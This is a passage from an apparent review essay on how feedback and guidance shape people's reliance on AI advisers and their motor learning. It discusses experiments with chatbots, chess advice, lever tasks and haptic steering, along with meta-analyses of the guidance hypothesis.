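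The gain may have been small partly because feedback made people's responses more extreme. With feedback, they went past the model's prediction in 21% of cases and moved away from it in 7%, compared with 8% and 3% without feedback. Large moves in either direction tended to reduce the benefit of the advice. People with feedback also gave the model less weight after following it had made their estimate worse, even though the model was more accurate than they were on average. This resembles the outcome bias that Yang and colleagues found.

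Everyone in these experiments used the same model, so the results can't show whether feedback helps people tell good models from bad ones. They do show that feedback can increase reliance on a useful partner, but in Jones and colleagues' Experiment 1, feedback mainly reduced reliance on advisers that were often wrong.

### Feedback combined with pay

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested feedback with a chatbot that people could choose to consult. In the paper's third study, 450 people solved puzzles designed to tempt them into a quick but wrong answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot gave the correct answer to a puzzle or confidently gave the tempting wrong one. About half the participants learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, and also earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. The others received neither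 feedback nor bonuses.

| | No feedback or bonus | Feedback and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct on a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only the puzzles where people consulted the chatbot. Feedback and bonuses together more than doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected, but people still followed most of it.

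Shaw and Nave did not test feedback and bonuses separately, so either could have caused the improvement. The last row suggests that much of it came from greater effort, because people with feedback and bonuses also did far better on a puzzle where they had no advice to judge. They could not have used the chatbot's record to identify which of its answers were wrong, because its errors came at random, so they had to work through the puzzles.

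In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying people for accuracy made them more willing to override the AI's wrong advice even without feedback, but they still said "I don't know" much less often than people who got no advice.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) provides clearer evidence of what feedback does, because it varied feedback without adding a bonus. As people made decisions with an AI system, their confidence in themselves moved closer to the confidence the system displayed. Feedback on each decision weakened this tendency. The tendency matters for language-model advice because people resist false answers best when they are confident of the truth. If a chatbot that sounds hesitant makes them less sure of a correct answer, or one that sounds confident makes them surer of a wrong one, their confidence becomes a worse guide to whether they are right.

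### When prompt feedback is impossible

Many professionals can't get the immediate, reliable feedback that these experiments provided. For this reason, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) gave no feedback to people making eight decisions with AI help. Delayed feedback is not a simple substitute, because players in Parakh and Feigh's study often blamed the wrong AI adviser when they saw the final result only after a series of decisions.

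Sources may help people who can't wait to find out whether an answer was right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a language model's answers came with sources, people relied more on its correct answers and less on its incorrect ones. People can check a source before they decide, but it helps only if they can understand it and it supports the answer.

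An organisation could also test a chatbot on questions with known answers. A tax office, for example, could give the chatbot 200 old cases and show staff how many it got right. Staff would have a record of its accuracy without waiting years for an appeal or an audit. But the old cases would need to resemble the new ones, and cases with settled answers may be easier than the ones staff most want help with.

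## Do the effects last when feedback stops?

Staff who practise with a chatbot on old tax cases will eventually move on to new ones, where nobody tells them whether the chatbot was right. The practice is worth the time only if its effects last. Feedback may teach staff how good the chatbot is, and so when to go along with it. It may also teach them to handle tax cases better themselves, and it could do either without the other.

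Results from people who are still receiving feedback don't show whether its effects on reliance or learning will last. Feedback can improve someone's work by showing them what to correct or by making them try harder, and both effects may end when the feedback does. In *Effect of Feedback on Performance in the Lane-Change Test* (Berthon-Donk, Grosjean and Rinkenauer, 2011), 40 people drove ten simulated stretches of road, following signs to change lanes. After each stretch, half of them saw how far they had strayed from the ideal path and how many signs they had missed or misread. These drivers changed lanes more accurately than the others, though they rated their own driving as worse. They received feedback throughout, so they may have learned to change lanes better or, as Berthon-Donk and colleagues acknowledge, may only have been more motivated.

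A retention test measures performance after the experimenter has taken away the feedback or the assistance. What to take away depends on the question:

| What people may have learned | Feedback in the test | Partner in the test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good the partner is | Removed | Present | Whether they rely on it when it is likely to do better than they would |
| How to do the task | Removed | Removed | How well they do alone |

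An inspector who learns to copy an aid that is 90% accurate could do well on the first test without improving on the second. In Wiczorek and Meyer's inspection task, students who trained with feedback on the better aid did worse when the feedback stopped than those who kept receiving it, so at least part of the benefit of feedback depended on its continuing.

A test a few minutes after practice may reflect tiredness, or an improvement that disappears overnight, so researchers who study how people learn movements prefer to test them again about a day later.

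### The guidance hypothesis

In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis. It holds that extra feedback improves performance while learners receive it but can weaken learning if they come to depend on it. Extra feedback is anything beyond what the task itself lets them see or feel, such as a score after each attempt, a display that runs during the movement or a machine that guides the hand. Under this hypothesis, learning should suffer more when the feedback guides people more strongly.

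This could happen in several ways. De Winter and Dodou write in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* that learners who rely on extra information pay less attention to the information in the task itself, and may start correcting errors too small to matter. Physical guidance also changes the task. A learner driver whose steering wheel turns partly by itself isn't practising how their own effort relates to the car's path, which they will need to know when the help stops.

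De Winter and Dodou illustrate this with an experiment in which people moved one hand towards a target while a robot pushed it sideways. With practice, they learned to move in a straight line despite the push. When the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing, their hands curved the opposite way because they were still compensating for the push. A driver could make the same kind of mistake when a steering assistant switches off.

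The classic test with physical guidance is *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994). People learned to move a lever to a target position without seeing their arm. For some, a physical block stopped the lever at the right place on 83% of practice trials. For others, the block appeared on 50% of trials at first, then 33%, then 16%. Two more groups were told their results instead, one on a frequent schedule and the other on a fading one.

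The block made every guided movement accurate. After the block was removed, the group that had practiced with it most often remembered the position worst, and the gap was especially large after a night's sleep. When people had to move to a new target, both groups with frequent feedback were less accurate than those with fading feedback.

However, the two schedules also differed in how much guidance they gave overall. The fading group met the block on about a third of all practice trials, so it made four times as many unguided movements as the other group (67% of trials against 17%). The retention test measured unguided movements. The experiment therefore supports giving less guidance, but a group that met the block on a constant third of trials might have done just as well.

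### What many experiments show together

The combined evidence on how often to give feedback is weak, although textbooks present the guidance hypothesis as an established principle. The hypothesis predicts that feedback after every trial helps during practice and hurts later. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) pooled 61 papers covering 2,228 people in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*. They found no significant effect of reducing feedback at any point, and no significant change between practice and a delayed test.

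A second, preregistered analysis reached a similar result. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* identified 74 suitable articles but could obtain usable data for only 37 studies, with 1,145 people. Those who had practised with less feedback did better by 0.06 standard deviations in immediate tests and by 0.21 in delayed ones. The hypothesis predicts such an increase, but it was not significant (p = 0.47).

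These results don't refute the hypothesis either, because most of the experiments were too small to test it. The 37 studies averaged 31 people each. An experiment that splits 31 people into two groups has about a 9% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.21 standard deviations. An 80% chance would require about 350 people in each group.

The results of single experiments conflict, as one would expect from studies of this size. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learned an unfamiliar way of coordinating the joints of one arm, with sounds as feedback on their performance. Those who heard the sounds on every trial remembered the movement better than those who heard them on half. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, groups received feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of trials in a balance task, and only the 67% group improved significantly. The paper presents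 this as support for the guidance hypothesis. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why feedback on 67% of trials would work when 33% didn't, and a significant improvement in one group doesn't establish that it improved more than the others.

Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. A beginner learning a complicated movement may not know which of many sensations to attend to, and feedback could help them find out. Someone repeating a simple movement to one target has less to discover, so they may gain little from feedback beyond being told where to stop.

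### Where feedback directs attention

Feedback can also do harm without creating dependence. In 1996 the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi published *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a meta-analysis of 607 effects based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse.

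Chance can't account for so many failures, because with about 39 observations behind each effect, a uniform benefit of 0.41 would appear as a loss only about one time in ten. It also didn't matter whether the feedback was praise or criticism. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that the result depends on whether feedback directs people's attention to the details of the task, to their motivation to do it, or to themselves. In *Feedback interventions* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1998), they explain that thinking about oneself uses up mental resources that the task needs. For example, a person who has just heard that they did badly may spend the next few minutes wondering what this means about them.

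Kluger and DeNisi studied feedback on people's own performance, but their theory suggests a risk in showing it beside a machine's. An inspector who sees "You 80%, aid 90%" learns which partner is more accurate, and also that a machine has beaten them. Showing which kinds of product the aid tends to misjudge would instead give the inspector something to look for in the next product. This information might also be more useful after the feedback stops, since the inspector could keep using it.

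The average of 0.41 doesn't show whether benefits last. An intervention could raise performance through extra effort without producing a lasting gain, or lower it temporarily while people try out a better method.

### Learning to steer with a machine's help

Researchers can use steering experiments to compare help from a display with help from a machine that moves the wheel. In *Effects of Concurrent Continuous Visual Feedback on Learning the Lane Keeping Task*, van Leeuwen, de Groot and colleagues asked 30 students without driving licences to keep a simulated car in the centre of its lane. For 14 of them, a dashboard display continuously showed how far the car was from the centre. All 30 students drove three eight-minute practice sessions, then one session without the display straight afterwards and another the next day.

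| | Last practice session: no display | Last practice session: display | Next day: no display before | Next day: display before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time within 10 cm of the lane centre | 13.2% | 18.0% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Time with the steering wheel almost still | 32.6% | 28.2% | 33.3% | 28.6% |

The display helped students stay very close to the centre by the end of practice (p = 0.029), but this advantage was gone by the next day. The students were still steering more busily then (p = 0.002). Van Leeuwen and colleagues think that the display drew attention to tiny errors, and that students who kept correcting them looked less far ahead along the road. Nobody drove without the display before practice began, so some of the difference in steering may have existed already.

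The accuracy results only partly support the guidance hypothesis. Students who had used the display ended up about as accurate as the others, so using it led to no lasting gain or loss in accuracy.

Guidance through the steering wheel has had better results. In *Haptic Guidance Can Enhance Motor Learning of a Steering Task* (Marchal Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2008), people who practised with guidance from a robotic steering wheel did slightly better immediately afterwards than people who practised without it, apparently because they had learned when to begin their turns.

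A follow-up by Marchal-Crespo, McHughen and colleagues (2009), *The effect of haptic guidance, aging, and initial skill level*, tested whether the benefit would last a week. Thirty younger adults and 32 older ones steered a virtual wheelchair along a winding line. In the first week, everyone drove the course 15 times without help. In the second week, everyone first drove it twice without help. One group then drove it 20 more times without help, while the other drove it 15 times with guidance and five without. In the third week, everyone drove it twice without help.

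The wheel adjusted how firmly it guided each person. At every instant, the computer calculated

next firmness = f × current firmness + g × size of the error,

where f is slightly less than 1 and g is a small positive number. When the driver stays on the line, the error is close to zero and the firmness gradually decays. If the error stays at a constant size e, the firmness settles at g × e/(1 − f), so a driver who halves their errors eventually receives half the guidance.

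Guidance greatly reduced errors while it was on. Older drivers' errors were usually about three times as large as younger drivers', but guidance at first brought them down to the same level. A week later, the younger drivers who had received guidance had improved more than those who had not (p = 0.042). That p-value is from a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Using a one-tailed test is hard to justify here because several earlier experiments had found that guidance hampers learning. Older drivers showed no significant benefit overall, though the less skilled among them did.

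The evidence that this guidance helps is therefore modest, but it shows no sign of the harm the guidance hypothesis predicts. This may be because the wheel taught people something they could not easily see for themselves. *A robotic wheelchair trainer*, in which a joystick guided children as they steered a real wheelchair, suggests that guidance is particularly good for teaching timing, such as when to start a turn or straighten up after it. In the lever experiment, by contrast, the block spared people the effort of remembering the position, which was the only thing they had to learn.

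*Haptic assistance impairs learning* reports the opposite result with a tracing task. For 100 trials, a device either pulled people's stylus towards the line or pushed it away. People whose stylus was pushed away made more errors in practice but fewer after ten minutes, after 24 hours and on a new line. However, the experiment doesn't establish that assistance impairs learning, as the title states, because no group practised without a force. The disturbance may have helped people learn without the assistance having hurt them.

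### Fading feedback out

If people come to depend on feedback, it can be reduced as they improve. The schedule can be fixed in advance, as with the lever, or depend on the learner's errors, as with the robotic wheel. A third method is to give feedback only when the learner makes a large error. De Winter and Dodou recommend this for cars, and describe an experiment in which learner drivers felt their seat vibrate when they were more than half a metre from the centre of the lane. Both during practice and afterwards, they drove more accurately than learners whose seats vibrated when they were near the centre. Drivers receive less of this feedback as they improve, so nobody has to plan a schedule. In that experiment, however, the advantage over drivers without lane feedback shrank once the vibrations stopped.

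People could also decide when to get help. In *Self-Control of Haptic Assistance for Motor Learning*, 9 of the 14 people who could choose asked for guidance in only a few blocks of practice. But differences between the practice groups on later tests were not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

The case for fading is based more on theory than on results. The lever experiment had no group that practised with the same amount of guidance spread evenly. Marchal Crespo and Reinkensmeyer found that people made smaller errors after guidance that adapted to errors than after fixed guidance, but the difference soon disappeared with more practice.

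Fading also depends on the task giving learners information they can use without feedback. A driver can still see the lane markings after the display is turned off, but an inspector who is no longer told about mistakes may have no other way to tell that a product was faulty. The same is true of someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. They can remember how good their partner was, but they can't update that knowledge. Reducing feedback to a small random sample would be safer than stopping it when people need to judge a partner. If a second inspector rechecked 1 product in 20 on a line that handles 200 a day, the first would get feedback on ten products a day, or about 200 in a month of working days.

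### When the AI gets worse partway

A change in the partner is a harder test of what people have learned about it, because knowledge that was accurate now leads to errors. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public data sets, covering 1,074 people, to see how well they coped when AI advice was poor. In the most relevant data set, 100 people worked through 30 chess problems. They chose a move, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the suggestions were right 80% of the time for the first 20 problems and 20% of the time for the last ten. For the other group, the order was reversed.

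In the group whose AI system got worse, the share of good final moves was as follows:

| Problems | AI accuracy | Good final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% |

The moves that players chose before seeing the suggestion did not get worse in the same way (p = 0.67 for the comparison between groups), so their results fell because they followed bad advice. They adjusted, gaining 12 percentage points between the first five problems after the change and the next five (95% confidence interval 5 to 19). But of the 48 players who had done reasonably well before, only four (8.3%) got back to at least 90% of their earlier score.

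That last figure understates how well players adjusted, because the earlier score included the help of a good AI system, which players could not recover by being more cautious. A fairer comparison is with how they would have scored by ignoring the suggestions. AI accuracy fell by 60 points and the players' score by 49, which is what would happen if they followed the suggestions on about 81% of problems, chosen at random, both before and just after the change. By the same calculation, they would have found a good move on their own only about 24% of the time. They scored 33% on the last five problems, which suggests that they had begun to tell good suggestions from bad ones. This is only a rough guide, because the last five problems may have been easier and players may not have followed suggestions at random.

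Liu did not compare players who received feedback with players who did not, so the reanalysis shows how far people adjusted but not whether feedback helped them adjust. A direct test would give feedback to only one of two groups before the change, then withhold it from both as the AI system got worse.

Another of the data sets comes closer to testing whether effects last. In it, 249 people solved two batches of logic problems with AI advice, and some of them took a tutorial between the batches. Among people who had misjudged their own performance in the first batch, the average error in self-assessment shrank by about a third after the tutorial. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for an unusually large error tend to have a smaller one the next time. But in the second batch, the tutorial made no detectable difference to how often people reached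 the right answer when the AI advice was wrong (a change of −1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −9 to 6).

Becoming warier of all advice is not a good adjustment either. In a data set on judging art, Liu found that people who did better when the AI advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Someone who rejects all advice after a few failures will look resilient until the AI system starts giving correct advice again.

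### After an update

The chess players faced a sudden and extreme change. By the formula for comparing two partners, telling 80% accuracy from 20% takes only about seven results before the change and seven after it, so ten problems were enough for someone who could see the outcomes. Ordinary software updates are harder to judge. Reliably detecting a drop from 90% to 70% would take about 60 results from each version, and a drop from 90% to 85% would take about 680 from each. Without feedback, people may also adjust too little, as they did in Holland and colleagues' experiment, and those who have stopped using an aid may not notice when it improves.

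After an update, a score from the old version may mislead people if it stays on the screen. If feedback has already faded out, they have only their memory of the old version to rely on. An organisation could deal with both problems by labelling each score with its version and bringing feedback back for a while after every update. It could also test the old and new versions on the same cases. This would take fewer cases than testing them on different ones, because only the cases where one version is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. Staff could look through those cases to see what had changed.
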